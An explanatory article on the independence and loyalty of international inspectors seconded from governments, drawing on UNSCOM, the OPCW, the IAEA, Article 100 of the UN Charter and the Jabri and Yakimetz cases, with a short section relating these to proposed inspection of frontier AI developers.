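# Vetting and loyalty of international inspectors seconded from national governments

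## Who inspectors work for

International inspectors visit a country's sites to check whether its government is keeping an agreement. So far most of this work has concerned weapons. Inspectors count missiles, take samples at chemical plants, or confirm that nuclear material is where the operator recorded it. Some are officials of a rival state that signed the same treaty. Others work for an international organization and, at least formally, answer only to it. But governments supply many of these organizations' staff, often by secondment, a fixed-term posting after which the employee returns to a job at home.

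Inspectors must see enough to judge whether the inspected state is complying, but whatever they see may reach their home state, the state of which they are nationals and perhaps also employees.

Few agreements give inspectors as much access as the terms Iraq had accepted when United Nations teams went in in 1991. According to the United Nations, those terms let the teams enter any site above or below ground, copy any record, photograph or remove any relevant item, interview people and send samples abroad. Narrower access protects more of the inspected state's secrets but leaves more places to hide a violation, so negotiators have to compromise. Even a modest inspection right lets outsiders learn things unrelated to the agreement, such as how a factory makes its legal products.

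### Three arrangements

How much this matters depends on who employs the inspector. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari distinguish three models in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* In the "party-on-party" model, states inspect each other. Their example is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

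A treaty can instead create a new body with its own inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, was established in 1997 together with the Chemical Weapons Convention. It verifies the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects the chemical industry (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025), and it has 193 member states (OPCW, 2026). Its roughly 100 inspectors are international civil servants, which means that the organization employs them and they answer only to it.

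The remaining option is to give the job to an existing organization. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, predates the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members rely on it for inspections. Its "safeguards" are checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

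Figures on how often states choose each arrangement come from the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, a project at Uppsala University in Sweden that compiles data on arms control agreements and how states carry them out. The whole database is large: the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) puts it at 128 treaties, from 1817 to 2021. In April 2026 the centre ran a two-day research sprint in which more than 20 teams worked with the data, and two of the resulting write-ups deal with inspectors. One is the piece by Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The other is by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*

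Both teams used the same 99 "verified compliance mechanisms" from 1959 to 2015. A mechanism is, roughly, one procedure in an agreement for checking on a party, and a treaty may contain several. The dataset codes each mechanism by the type of inspector, the purpose of the check (initial, updated, challenged or completed) and the access that inspectors receive. Chennery and colleagues cross-tabulated the type of inspector against whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. They give 58 of 61 for the bilateral mechanisms and percentages for the multilateral ones. The multilateral counts below are calculated from those percentages.

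| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| States inspect each other | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| A body that the treaty created | 3 (5%), together with the row below | 10 (26%) |
| An existing organization | included in the row above | 8 (21%) |

Mutual inspection is manageable between two governments but very hard to coordinate among a hundred or more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this explains why organizations do nearly half of the inspecting under multilateral agreements and almost none under bilateral ones. Under both types of agreement, though, the most common arrangement is for states to inspect each other.

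The write-ups differ on the number of treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues trace the 99 mechanisms to 33 treaties, and Chennery and colleagues trace them to 31 agreements. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, a third product of the sprint, also worked with 31. None of them explains the discrepancy, but it doesn't affect the percentages, which are shares of mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that bilateral treaties use party-on-party inspectors 95% of the time, which could be misread as a share of treaties. A treaty with a dozen inspection procedures counts a dozen times, so a few long and detailed agreements may weigh heavily in the bilateral figure. These are also quick analyses, and the data stop in 2015. They are good enough to show a large difference between bilateral and multilateral practice, but little should depend on the exact percentages.

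### Where loyalty becomes a problem

When states inspect each other, everyone expects inspectors to be openly loyal to their own governments. The Soviet hosts at Votkinsk knew that the American inspectors worked for Washington and that their job was to report to it. The treaty's limits on what inspectors could examine protected the Soviet side, as did the presence of its own inspectors at the plant in Utah. The access data are consistent with this. Chennery and colleagues found that when treaty parties inspect each other, the mechanisms concentrate on close access to particular items, while inspectors from international organizations receive access to broader areas, which presumably gives them more chances to see something unrelated to the treaty.

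Openly partisan inspectors can still be part of a strict regime. Wan and colleagues scored the intensity of agreements' verification from 0 to 100, and three of the four highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow: START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). They attribute this to symmetry, since both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks. The scores depend on weights the team chose, which count inspectors' independence for less than depth of access, so a ranking that gave neutrality more weight would look different. Still, the result suggests that two evenly matched rivals can verify an agreement strictly without neutral inspectors.

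Multilateral inspections lack the symmetry of bilateral ones. A small country that admits inspectors from an international organization has no team of its own inspecting another country in return. It admits them on the understanding that they report to the organization and not to any government, and other states accept the findings on the same understanding. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count this among the advantages of a neutral secretariat, because its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. If an inspector secretly serves a home state, the inspected state loses secrets it never agreed to share with that government and gains a credible reason to reject the inspectors' conclusions.

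The loyalty problem therefore arises in the bodies that treaties create and in existing organizations that take on inspection work. These account for only 21 of the 99 mechanisms, but Chennery and colleagues found that they conducted 9 of the 13 "challenge" verifications, the kind used in adversarial situations. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because parties would trust each other's inspectors least when one has accused another.

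### The inspectors in Iraq

Two other organizations supply much of the evidence on divided loyalty. The UN Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear work. More than a thousand people from over 40 countries served on inspection teams, many of them on loan from governments. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which took over its mandate. UNMOVIC (2002) pointed out that its own staff were UN employees. Security Council resolutions created both bodies, which otherwise resemble organizations created by treaties.

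American intelligence worked through UNSCOM. In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that it had collected intelligence inside Iraq at UNSCOM's request, given the commission's leaders the part that concerned disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The media-criticism group FAIR quotes a New York Times passage in which US officials said that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In March the Washington Post reported a separate operation that UNSCOM had not known about and that had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly on that report, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied that it had ever spied for anybody.

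These are two different failures. The evidence for the first is much firmer, and it did not require a disloyal inspector. The forces that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, as the former inspector Scott Ritter said at the time, so anyone who investigated the hiding of weapons would also learn about the president's security. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials called the extra information a byproduct of the inspectors' mission. That may well be true, but it would have done little to reassure Baghdad. In the second case, if the Post was right, technicians on loan from Washington used the commission as cover and deceived the people they were supposed to be working for.

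Time reported that France, Britain and Russia, like the United States, had sent intelligence and weapons experts to serve on the teams, and that the Russians included a senior KGB officer. UNMOVIC employed its inspectors directly, but as they arrived in Baghdad, its chairman, Hans Blix, said that he could not rule out spies among them and would order any he found off the team, according to a Reuters report cited by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

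### Frontier AI

Some researchers now want international inspection of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI models, which a small number of companies build. These companies have two kinds of secrets that matter for inspection.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training produces them at great expense, but they are stored as a computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Some developers publish their weights, while others guard them closely. An inspector who has toured a missile factory can describe a missile to the government at home but cannot bring one back, whereas an inspector who copied a file of weights would bring back the model itself. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better or cheaper models. Many are short enough to remember, so an inspector could take them home without copying anything.

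No international AI inspectorate exists, and governments have not agreed to create one. Berkowitz reported in September 2026 that the United States and China would hold talks called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, President Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while President Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

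The proposals come from scholars. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that limits on frontier AI development can be verified and independently audited. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) explore what the two leading AI powers could verify about each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues come closest to proposing an inspectorate. They want a new organization modeled on the OPCW, and they list how to staff it as an open question.

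## The duty of independence in Article 100

Article 100 of the UN Charter, signed in 1945, is the best-known statement of the rule that international civil servants answer only to their organization. Later organizations copied it, including the two that inspect nuclear and chemical sites, so its wording largely determines what inspectors may do for their home states and what those states may ask of them.

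### Three rules in 84 words

Article 100 of the UN Charter begins with a rule that the Secretary-General and UN staff, in their official work, "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government" or any other outside authority. Seeking instructions is enough for a breach, so an official who phones the foreign ministry at home for guidance has broken the rule even if the call goes unanswered. "Receive" is harder to take literally, because no official can stop an ambassador from issuing an order. The UN's staff regulations use "accept" instead, which is probably the sensible reading. Under that reading, an official who gets an unwelcome order and ignores it has done nothing wrong.

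Article 100 bars the Secretary-General and UN staff from taking instructions from any government, not only their own. In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, an Oxford lecture he gave as Secretary-General, Hammarskjöld (1961) recalled the American investigations of US citizens on the UN staff in 1952 and 1953. The Secretary-General at the time took the view that dismissing someone on a government's suspicion alone would amount to taking instructions.

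Staff must also refrain from any action that "might reflect on their position as international officials", which means anything that could make others doubt whom they work for. Because the rule says "might", a breach requires no proof of harm or of a government's involvement. The rule also omits the words "in the performance of their duties", so it applies to what officials do in their own time.

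Under the second paragraph, each member state undertakes to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to seek to influence how staff carry them out, so even a failed attempt is a breach. But the duty concerns influence over the work, and it is much less clear that a government breaches it by asking an official for information, let alone by listening to what an official volunteers.

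The UN has sometimes read these rules strictly. In 1987 a staff member was being considered for the French Légion d'honneur for earlier government service. According to the United Nations repertory of practice on Article 100, the Legal Counsel advised that the staff member could accept it only after leaving the UN. The staff regulations of the time barred every government honour except those for war service and left the Secretary-General no discretion. The Legal Counsel traced the ban to the duty Article 100 places on states.

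### From the League to the Charter

Before the First World War, member governments staffed international bureaux with seconded officials. The earliest plan for the secretariat of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, followed this practice, with nine national secretaries serving in turn, each with a national staff. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, built a single international staff instead. Under its regulations, officials had to act only in the League's interests and could not seek or receive instructions from any government.

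The League's member states made no matching promise. The League's founding treaty did not mention the secretariat's independence. Tavadian (2024), in *The international civil service*, a legal study of how that independence developed, points out that only the staff regulations protected it. Hammarskjöld thought the League years had proved that an independent staff could work and that governments could undermine it, as Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany had done by pressuring their nationals on the staff.

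Because of that experience, the drafters of the Charter moved the rule into the treaty and added the duty on states. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly proposed it at the San Francisco conference in 1945, and the other delegations accepted it unanimously. Later that year, at a preparatory meeting in London, one delegation suggested that governments should have to consent before the UN hired their nationals. Most states rejected the idea because governments could use a say over appointments to pressure the Secretary-General.

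### The same duty for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the rule to inspectors by name. Article VIII, paragraph 46, which the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003) quotes in full, lists "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff" and repeats the Charter's rules on instructions and conduct almost word for word. The next paragraph contains the duty on states. Article VII of the IAEA Statute has the same pattern but, unlike the Charter, also bars staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their official duties. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with confidential information in a separate annex. Inspectors enter factories, so the drafters of both treaties, unlike those of the Charter, had a reason to think about secrets.

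None of these clauses mentions secondment, but a code of conduct for the UN system does. An advisory board of nine experts wrote the first version in 1954, and the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which now maintains it, revised it in 2025. Under the current text, ICSC's *Standards of conduct for the international civil service*, officials do not represent their governments or promote their policies, and this "applies equally to those on secondment from Governments". An inspector on loan from a defence ministry therefore has the same duty of independence as a career colleague.

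The revision also made the language stricter. Under the earlier wording, which remains in ICSC's *Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service* (2023), officials "should not seek nor should they accept" outside instructions. They now "shall neither seek nor receive" them, and must also consider how their conduct may look to others. The ban covers instructions from any outside "person or entity", which plainly includes a company that tries to direct an inspector, whereas the Charter's word "authority" leaves some doubt about whether companies are covered.

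The Standards get their force indirectly. Tavadian notes that the 1954 version was not binding, but the UN wrote its content into the staff regulations, and tribunals have relied on it in employment disputes. The ICSC uses softer language for governments, writing that neither they nor organizations "should" put officials in a position where their national and international loyalties may conflict. Secondment from a government with a strong interest in the inspected state seems bound to put an inspector in that position.

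### Independence and the duties around it

Tavadian checked the rules of 35 randomly chosen organizations for four principles: integrity, loyalty, independence and impartiality. According to his table, independence is the only one that all 35 recognize. Integrity is missing from one organization's rules, loyalty from two and impartiality from four. He cites this kind of agreement to argue that independence has become a general principle of law, which would bind an organization even if its founding treaty never mentioned it. But he also shows that organizations apply the principle in very different ways, so the agreement is shallow. Anyone founding a new inspectorate would be unwise to leave independence out of the treaty.

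A single act can breach several of these principles, but they are distinct. Independence concerns who directs the work, and impartiality concerns whether the work favours a side. In 1986 the Secretary-General told a committee of the General Assembly that independence was not an end in itself. It lets officials be impartial, and states trust them for that impartiality.

An official can lose either independence or impartiality while keeping the other. In 2017 a UN under-secretary-general who had been a Chinese diplomat ordered a Uighur activist out of a UN forum, and later said on Chinese state television that "we will undoubtedly defend our country's interests". Tavadian treats this as a failure of impartiality, and it would be one even if Beijing had given him no instructions. An inspector who carried out a fair inspection on his ministry's orders would be impartial but not independent.

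Many lawyers use "neutrality" and "impartiality" interchangeably, though neutrality often refers to staying out of public disputes. Integrity is broader and mostly means honesty. The head of the UN Environment Programme had to leave in 2018 after an audit found that he had spent almost $500,000 on flights and hotels in 22 months. No foreign ministry was involved. Carelessness can breach confidentiality. United Nations Dispute Tribunal (2023) describes a security employee who printed confidential emails in 2017, lost the printout and told nobody. A blog published them the next day. The UN censured him and cut his pay grade by four steps.

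Spying is harder to classify, but Tavadian treats it mainly as disloyalty, because spies usually steal things unrelated to their official work and often do that work well as cover. In 1978 the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the UN who were trying to obtain US Navy documents on anti-submarine warfare. One was a human resources officer, and Moscow did not need to direct his personnel work for him to spy. The distinction works less well for inspectors, because their official work gives them access to secrets. Even so, an inspector could follow the organization's instructions exactly, write a fair report and send a copy of everything home. The rule on instructions leaves a gap here, since it would apply only if someone at home had asked for the copies.

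### "No neutral men"

A more basic objection is that no civil servant can be truly impartial. Hammarskjöld began his 1961 lecture with it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had told the American columnist Walter Lippmann in an interview that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men", and Lippmann concluded that Moscow no longer believed in impartial civil servants. Hammarskjöld was not sure that this described Soviet views accurately, but he had heard the same idea from non-communists and thought it needed an answer. He also had a personal stake, since the Soviet Union was then accusing him of bias in the UN's operation in the Congo.

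Sceptics argue that everyone has political loyalties, and that these shape what people do whenever their instructions leave them a choice. They add that international officials have a lot of choice, because governments that disagree with each other give them vague instructions. They conclude that the staff will always serve one side or another, and that the honest course is to admit this and fill the secretariat with national officials who openly represent their governments.

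Hammarskjöld accepted that officials have loyalties, and he did not ask them to be without sympathies or ideals. At a press conference two weeks later he went further, saying that there was no neutral man but there could be neutral action.

He rejected the premise that loyalties must decide what people do. He argued that officials can notice their own leanings and keep them from influencing their actions, and that every judge has the same obligation.

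He argued that officials cannot always avoid taking a stand that some government dislikes, because the Charter allows governments to give the Secretary-General political tasks. Officials can limit their own discretion by relying on the Charter, law and past resolutions, and by consulting governments. Some personal judgement remains, and for that he relied on integrity and conscience.

The judge comparison shows that neutral action is possible, since people with strong opinions do apply rules against their own side. It doesn't show how often they do so, or how an outsider could tell. Hammarskjöld's test is whether the official "knows himself to be free" of such influences, and an inspected state can't observe what an inspector knows about himself. Judges also give public reasons for rulings that a higher court can overturn, whereas a conversation between an inspector and an old colleague from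 the ministry leaves nothing to review.

Khrushchev's side has the stronger argument about incentives, and Hammarskjöld partly conceded it. He said that an official on loan for a year or two is in a different psychological position from one who expects no further career with the government at home. He wanted some seconded staff for their skills, but he warned against letting short-term officials exceed about a third of the secretariat and against giving seconded staff assignments where their nationality might be awkward. Inspecting a rival of one's home state seems a clear example of such an assignment.

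The Soviet government also did much to make Khrushchev's remark true of its own citizens. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet under-secretary-general who defected in 1978, said that half of the Soviet nationals working for the UN in New York and Geneva were intelligence officers or had intelligence assignments. Tavadian also cites Brian Urquhart, a senior British UN official, who said that Soviet colleagues seemed to compete to be first to pass his office's papers to their delegation. Shevchenko, as a defector, had reasons to exaggerate, but Urquhart was describing what he had seen. Their accounts are evidence of what one government demanded of its people, but provide little evidence about human nature in general.

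But both men were arguing about bias in decisions. Leaking is a separate problem, because an inspector could act neutrally in Hammarskjöld's sense and still leak, unless neutrality also covers what inspectors tell people after work.

### A censure without an instruction

Few cases test Article 100 against a real official. One of the clearest is Judgement 377 of the United Nations Administrative Tribunal, *Jabri against the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (1986). Tarek Jabri ran the Middle East and Arabic unit of the UN's radio and visual services. In 1981 the Secretary-General presented a plan to reorganize that division to a committee of member states, and the Yemen Arab Republic proposed a rival plan. Yemen's delegate thanked "constructive elements" in the UN's information department for their help. The British delegate objected that staff had no right to decide on their own to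 help governments draft papers.

An investigation found that Yemen's mission had given Jabri 10 or 12 copies of an early draft of the plan, and that he had handed them to colleagues without saying where they came from and encouraged some of them to promote the plan among delegations. Several refused. The investigation could not show that he had helped write the plan beyond supplying documents. In July 1983 the Secretary-General censured Jabri in writing for becoming "an instrument of unauthorized communication" between a delegation and the secretariat.

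The tribunal upheld the censure in November 1986. It quoted Article 100 and the staff regulations, but it never found that Yemen had instructed Jabri. He seems to have just thought that Yemen's plan was better. The case therefore supports a broad reading of the conduct rule, under which officials can breach their duty by helping a government of their own accord. It also shows that the consequences can be mild, since censure was the lightest penalty available, below suspension without pay, demotion and dismissal. The matter took more than five years. Yemen was not a party to the case, which was between Jabri and the Secretary-General.

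### Three harder examples

Suppose an inspector sees an unusual production process at a chemical plant and describes it, unasked, to a former colleague in the home ministry. Nobody sought or gave an instruction, so the rule on instructions does not apply. The conduct rule almost certainly does, as it did to Jabri, and so does the separate duty of confidentiality. The home state is in a stronger legal position than the inspector because it did not try to influence anything. One could argue that a government that keeps and uses such information fails to respect the international character of the inspector's job, but the text does not say so, and a government's lawyers could easily deny it.

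An inspector may have lunch with someone from the home state's embassy. The ICSC makes it a duty to maintain good relations with governments, and it accepts that secretariats and member states exchange information through established channels. But officials may not act as go-betweens with their own government unless the head of the organization asks them to. An older edition of the Standards, which the tribunal quoted in Jabri's case, said that staff who gave technical help to a delegation should tell their superior. At lunch, small talk or a conversation about the inspector's pension is fine. A question about what the team found last week is a request to break the rules, and a suggestion about which site to visit next is an attempt at influence that Article 100 clearly prohibits. It can be hard to prove which of these conversations took place.

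Article 100 binds "the staff", so it mostly does not cover an inspector who says nothing until the posting ends and then tells their ministry everything. Secrecy duties continue after departure, but they come from other rules. The organization also can no longer use its usual punishments, which are suspension, demotion and dismissal.

### Who can enforce it

Tavadian argues that under Article 100, officials and states owe each other no direct duty of independence. Officials owe their independence to the organization that employs them, and states owe their restraint to the organization and to the other member states.

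He reaches this conclusion by asking what law could govern a direct duty. If it were a state's own law, that state could take officials to its own courts for breaking it, which would give governments the kind of pressure that Article 100 exists to prevent. If it were international law, the difficulty would be that individuals generally lack standing, except in special fields such as human rights. An employment tribunal made a similar point about accusations of disloyalty in 1955, warning that if any one of an organization's 72 member states could force an inquiry into an official, all staff would work in insecurity.

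The argument about national courts shows why direct duties would be harmful, but it doesn't show that they don't exist, and states could write a treaty that gave individuals rights. Tavadian's view does, however, describe how the system works now. Officials are still subject to criminal law under this view. Germany imprisoned a NATO employee for selling military secrets to Russia, but it did so under its ordinary laws and not for a breach of independence.

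Under Article 100, an inspected state that believes an inspector has leaked its secrets has no claim against the inspector. It must either complain to the organization and hope for a disciplinary case, or accuse the inspector's home state of breaking its promise to fellow members. An inspector whose own government is applying pressure has no direct claim either and must rely on the organization to object. Both therefore depend on the organization's willingness to confront a member state, possibly one that pays a large part of its budget.

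In 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW, asked the organization's Executive Council to call for the resignation of the Director-General, José Bustani. The motion failed, with 17 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions, short of the required two-thirds. The United States then had a special session of all member states convened, where they dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani said that they had bowed to political pressure, while the OPCW replied that they had lost confidence in him. *Casenote*, a journal commentary on the case, reports that the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many organizations, set the dismissal aside. The tribunal's job was to decide whether the OPCW had respected the terms of his appointment, and it had no power to rule on the conduct of the United States.

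Article 100 contains no penalty for a state that breaks it and names no body to decide whether a state has done so. In the 1980s, as governments arrested and detained more UN staff, the General Assembly repeatedly called on states to respect the staff's immunities and asked the Secretary-General to act. The firmest response came in 1987, when the heads of the UN organizations agreed that if a state clearly violated these immunities and the employing organization could not protect its official, the Secretary-General should ask them to suspend all but humanitarian operations in that country. That measure dealt with arrests, which are visible, and not with private requests from an official's own government. It would also work poorly for an inspectorate, because a state with something to hide might welcome a halt to inspections.

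## Secondment and who controls the inspector's career

Article 100 forbids governments to influence how an inspector works, but they can still decide what job the inspector gets afterwards. How much that matters depends on the terms of the posting, including who pays and promotes the inspector.

### Five kinds of appointment

The simplest arrangement is direct recruitment. The organization hires someone who has no other employer, and no government has to agree.

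A seconded official already works for a government. Under *Secondment from government service*, part of a staffing manual for the UN Secretariat, the UN appoints and pays the official for a limited period, and UN staff rules apply. The official keeps the right to return to the government job, along with promotion and pension rights there. The government's mission to the UN must consent before the posting starts and before every extension.

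The UN treats anyone who may still have a government contract as seconded, unless they can show that they resigned and that the government accepted the resignation. So an official on unpaid leave from a ministry doesn't count as a direct recruit. But a government can apparently keep its say over an appointment by declining to accept the official's resignation.

Gratis personnel stay on their government's payroll, and the UN divides them into two types. Type I covers interns, associate experts and technical cooperation experts. According to the United Nations (1997), type II consisted mainly of military officers and people working in areas such as peacekeeping, humanitarian aid and international tribunals. An inspector would normally belong to type II.

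International organizations also lend staff to each other. According to *Onboarding methods summary*, a loan normally lasts up to a year, and the person works under the receiving organization's supervision but the lending organization's staff rules. Since the person returns to another international organization, the loan gives no government new leverage over them. An inspectorate could borrow experienced staff from the IAEA or the OPCW this way.

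Governments can also pay for experts under an arrangement outside the ordinary rules. UNSCOM, the commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, got most of its professionals this way. UN documents often call them "seconded" too, although the UN did not pay them.

| Appointment | Who selects | Who pays | Who can end it | Who promotes | Does Article 100 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recruitment | The organization | The organization | The organization | The organization | Yes |
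| Secondment from a government | The organization, with the government's consent | The organization | The organization; the government can refuse an extension | The organization during the posting, the government at home | Yes |
| Gratis personnel, type II | The organization, from people whom governments nominate | The government | Either side, with a month's notice | The government | Not as staff, but they sign a similar promise |
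| Loan between organizations | The two organizations | Usually the lender, sometimes with repayment | The two organizations | The lender | Yes for UN staff; other organizations have similar rules |
| Government-paid experts at UNSCOM | Governments, at UNSCOM's request | The government | In practice, the government | The government | Not as UN employees |

Secondment is the hardest of these to classify, because three parties have rights in it. In Higgins (1964), the UN Administrative Tribunal held that the organizations involved could not change the terms of a secondment on their own, according to the headnote in *Decisions of administrative tribunals of the United Nations and related inter-governmental organizations*.

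The right to return also varies in strength. In a case before the UN Dispute Tribunal (2025) about a secondment between two UN bodies, one side argued that UN Secretariat staff keep a claim to their old position, while UNICEF staff can return only if they successfully apply for a post. A weak right probably gives the home employer more influence, because an official with a guaranteed job has less need to please it.

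### The Yakimetz case

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator, had worked for the UN from 1969 to 1974. In July 1977 the Soviet mission in New York recommended him for another post, according to the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgment No. 333* (1987). The UN offered him five years as a reviser in its Russian translation service, "on secondment from the USSR Government". But his letter of appointment did not mention secondment and listed "None" under "Special Conditions".

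Yakimetz moved to a programme planning office in 1981. Near the end of his five years, the UN asked the Soviet mission to obtain its government's consent to one more year, and the mission gave it in November 1982. The UN's lawyers described this exchange in the pleadings collected in the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333*. This time the letter of appointment, which he signed without comment, contained the words "on secondment from the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics".

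By February 1983 the head of his UN office wanted to keep him after his contract ended in December, but the Soviet authorities were thinking of replacing him with someone they had already chosen. There was a suggestion that he go to Moscow to train this successor, but the UN refused him leave for the trip. On 9 February he applied for asylum in the United States. The next day he resigned from the Soviet foreign ministry and assured the Secretary-General that he would continue in his UN job.

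The UN put him on special leave with full pay from 1 March and soon barred him from its buildings. It promoted him in June but kept the ban in place.

Yakimetz wanted to stay, and his head of office praised his work and intended to recommend an extension. The General Assembly had decided in 1982 that staff who completed five years of good service on fixed-term contracts should receive "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. In November the personnel office turned him down on instructions from the Secretary-General's office. Nobody had consulted his head of office, who called this "extraordinary".

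On 21 December, five days before Yakimetz's contract ended, the UN's head of personnel wrote to him that his position differed from that of most staff with similar records because his contract was based on a secondment. His government had agreed to release him for one year, so he could not expect a renewal "without the involvement of all the parties originally concerned".

On 4 January 1984 a UN spokesman said Yakimetz could apply for any position, including his old one, and would receive the same consideration as other applicants. That day The New York Times quoted Emilio de Olivares, a senior aide to the Secretary-General, as saying "We didn't extend it because we can't". He said Soviet consent was essential and "the Soviets refused". Yakimetz applied for a job on 9 January. He said he never received an acknowledgement, and the UN did not dispute this.

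He had meanwhile gone to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which rejected his claim in Judgement 333 on 8 June 1984. It found that he had been on secondment and had no legal right to expect another contract. It also inferred from the December letter that the Secretary-General had given him the consideration the Assembly required, though it criticized the Secretary-General for not saying so clearly at the time. It rejected the suggestion that he had sought a government's instructions or put its wishes above the UN's interests.

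The tribunal's president, Endre Ustor, wrote separately that an organization needed the government's consent to extend a secondment or convert it into any other appointment. A vice-president, Arnold Kean, dissented. He thought the writer of the letter had made the basic mistake of assuming that someone with no right to expect renewal also had no chance of a career appointment.

A committee of member states then asked the International Court of Justice whether the tribunal had failed to consider if any legal obstacle prevented the UN from employing Yakimetz further, and whether the tribunal had made an error of law relating to the Charter. On 27 May 1987 the court answered no to both questions, unanimously on the first and by 11 votes to 3 on the second, according to a summary by the United Nations (1987).

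The judges declined to retry the case. They read the tribunal as having implicitly decided that there was no absolute legal obstacle to giving Yakimetz another appointment. The Secretary-General's lawyers had already conceded this to the tribunal, which is hard to reconcile with what de Olivares had told the newspaper. The court acknowledged that the tribunal might have taken such statements as evidence that the lack of Soviet consent had mattered more than the Secretary-General admitted. But the tribunal had not done so, and even if it had misjudged the facts, that was not an error about the Charter.

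Judges Schwebel, Jennings and Evensen dissented on the second question. Schwebel (1987), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, argued that the Secretary-General had given Yakimetz's candidacy no real consideration. He relied on the December letter, in which the UN had given the secondment as its reason for refusing, and on the unanswered application of January 1984. He also doubted that the Secretary-General could have been seriously considering Yakimetz for a permanent career while regarding his eating lunch in the cafeteria as potentially disruptive. Schwebel complained that the UN had offered only its own assurances, made after the dispute began, and that neither the tribunal nor the court had found any evidence to support them.

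On the facts, the dissenters have the better case. The majority's answer is easier to defend as a narrow ruling on what counts as an error about the Charter, but it left open what secondment means, which is the issue that matters most for other seconded officials. The United States had asked the court to clarify this, but the court replied that the question was not before it.

### What the case means for seconded inspectors

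Governments have less legal power than Ustor thought. A government must consent to the extension of a secondment, but by the Secretary-General's own account it cannot veto a new appointment. The United States made the same argument in its pleadings, adding that Yakimetz had ended the secondment himself when he gave up his right to return.

This distinction did not help him in practice. UN officials behaved as though Moscow had a veto, but the court saw no evidence of illegal Soviet pressure. The Soviet government was entitled to refuse its consent, and its refusal gave the UN a reason to let him go. An official who loses the home government's support can therefore also lose the international job, even if no court can identify a breach of Article 100.

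A seconded inspector with six months left on a contract may have to draft a finding that embarrasses an ally of the home state. The home ministry can put pressure on the inspector without mentioning the finding, because the inspector knows the ministry has to approve any extension. Short contracts make this worse because they come up for renewal more often. In a case before a tribunal of the Council of Europe, an official's first secondment lasted one year.

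Yakimetz is an extreme example, though. Few seconded officials seek asylum, and his presence in the building during the Cold War was more awkward for the UN than an ordinary dispute with a ministry would be. The UN also partly resisted Moscow by refusing to release him for the trip in early 1983, paying him until his contract ended and promoting him after he had broken with his government. The case suggests that a government has little power to remove a seconded official mid-contract if the official wants to stay, but much more power when the contract comes up for renewal.

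### How UNSCOM got its inspectors

UNSCOM depended on governments even more heavily. Ewen Buchanan, who joined it in September 1995 and later became UNMOVIC's public information officer, said in his *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001) that governments supplied and paid the professional staff, while the UN paid support staff such as accountants, secretaries and travel clerks. An inspector from the British army stayed on the army's payroll and received around $100 a day from the UN for a hotel and other local costs.

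Buchanan was recruited informally. UNSCOM needed to replace a departing official and asked the British Foreign Office to find somebody. Buchanan had already left the Foreign Office, but a former colleague offered him the job and said the government would pay. So even someone with no government post to return to could be recruited through a ministry and paid by the government.

Money was one reason for the arrangement. UNSCOM was short of funds, so free staff must have been very hard to refuse. The Security Council did not put UNSCOM on the UN's regular budget, and the original idea was that governments would contribute what they could. France gave protective suits and gas masks, Britain gave computers, and Germany provided helicopter support. For other costs, UNSCOM received about $60 million from frozen Iraqi assets that the United States had transferred to the UN. When that money ran out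 after three or four years, UNSCOM relied mainly on cash from Gulf states until it began to receive a share of Iraq's oil revenue. Its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, complained that he had to spend much of his time raising money.

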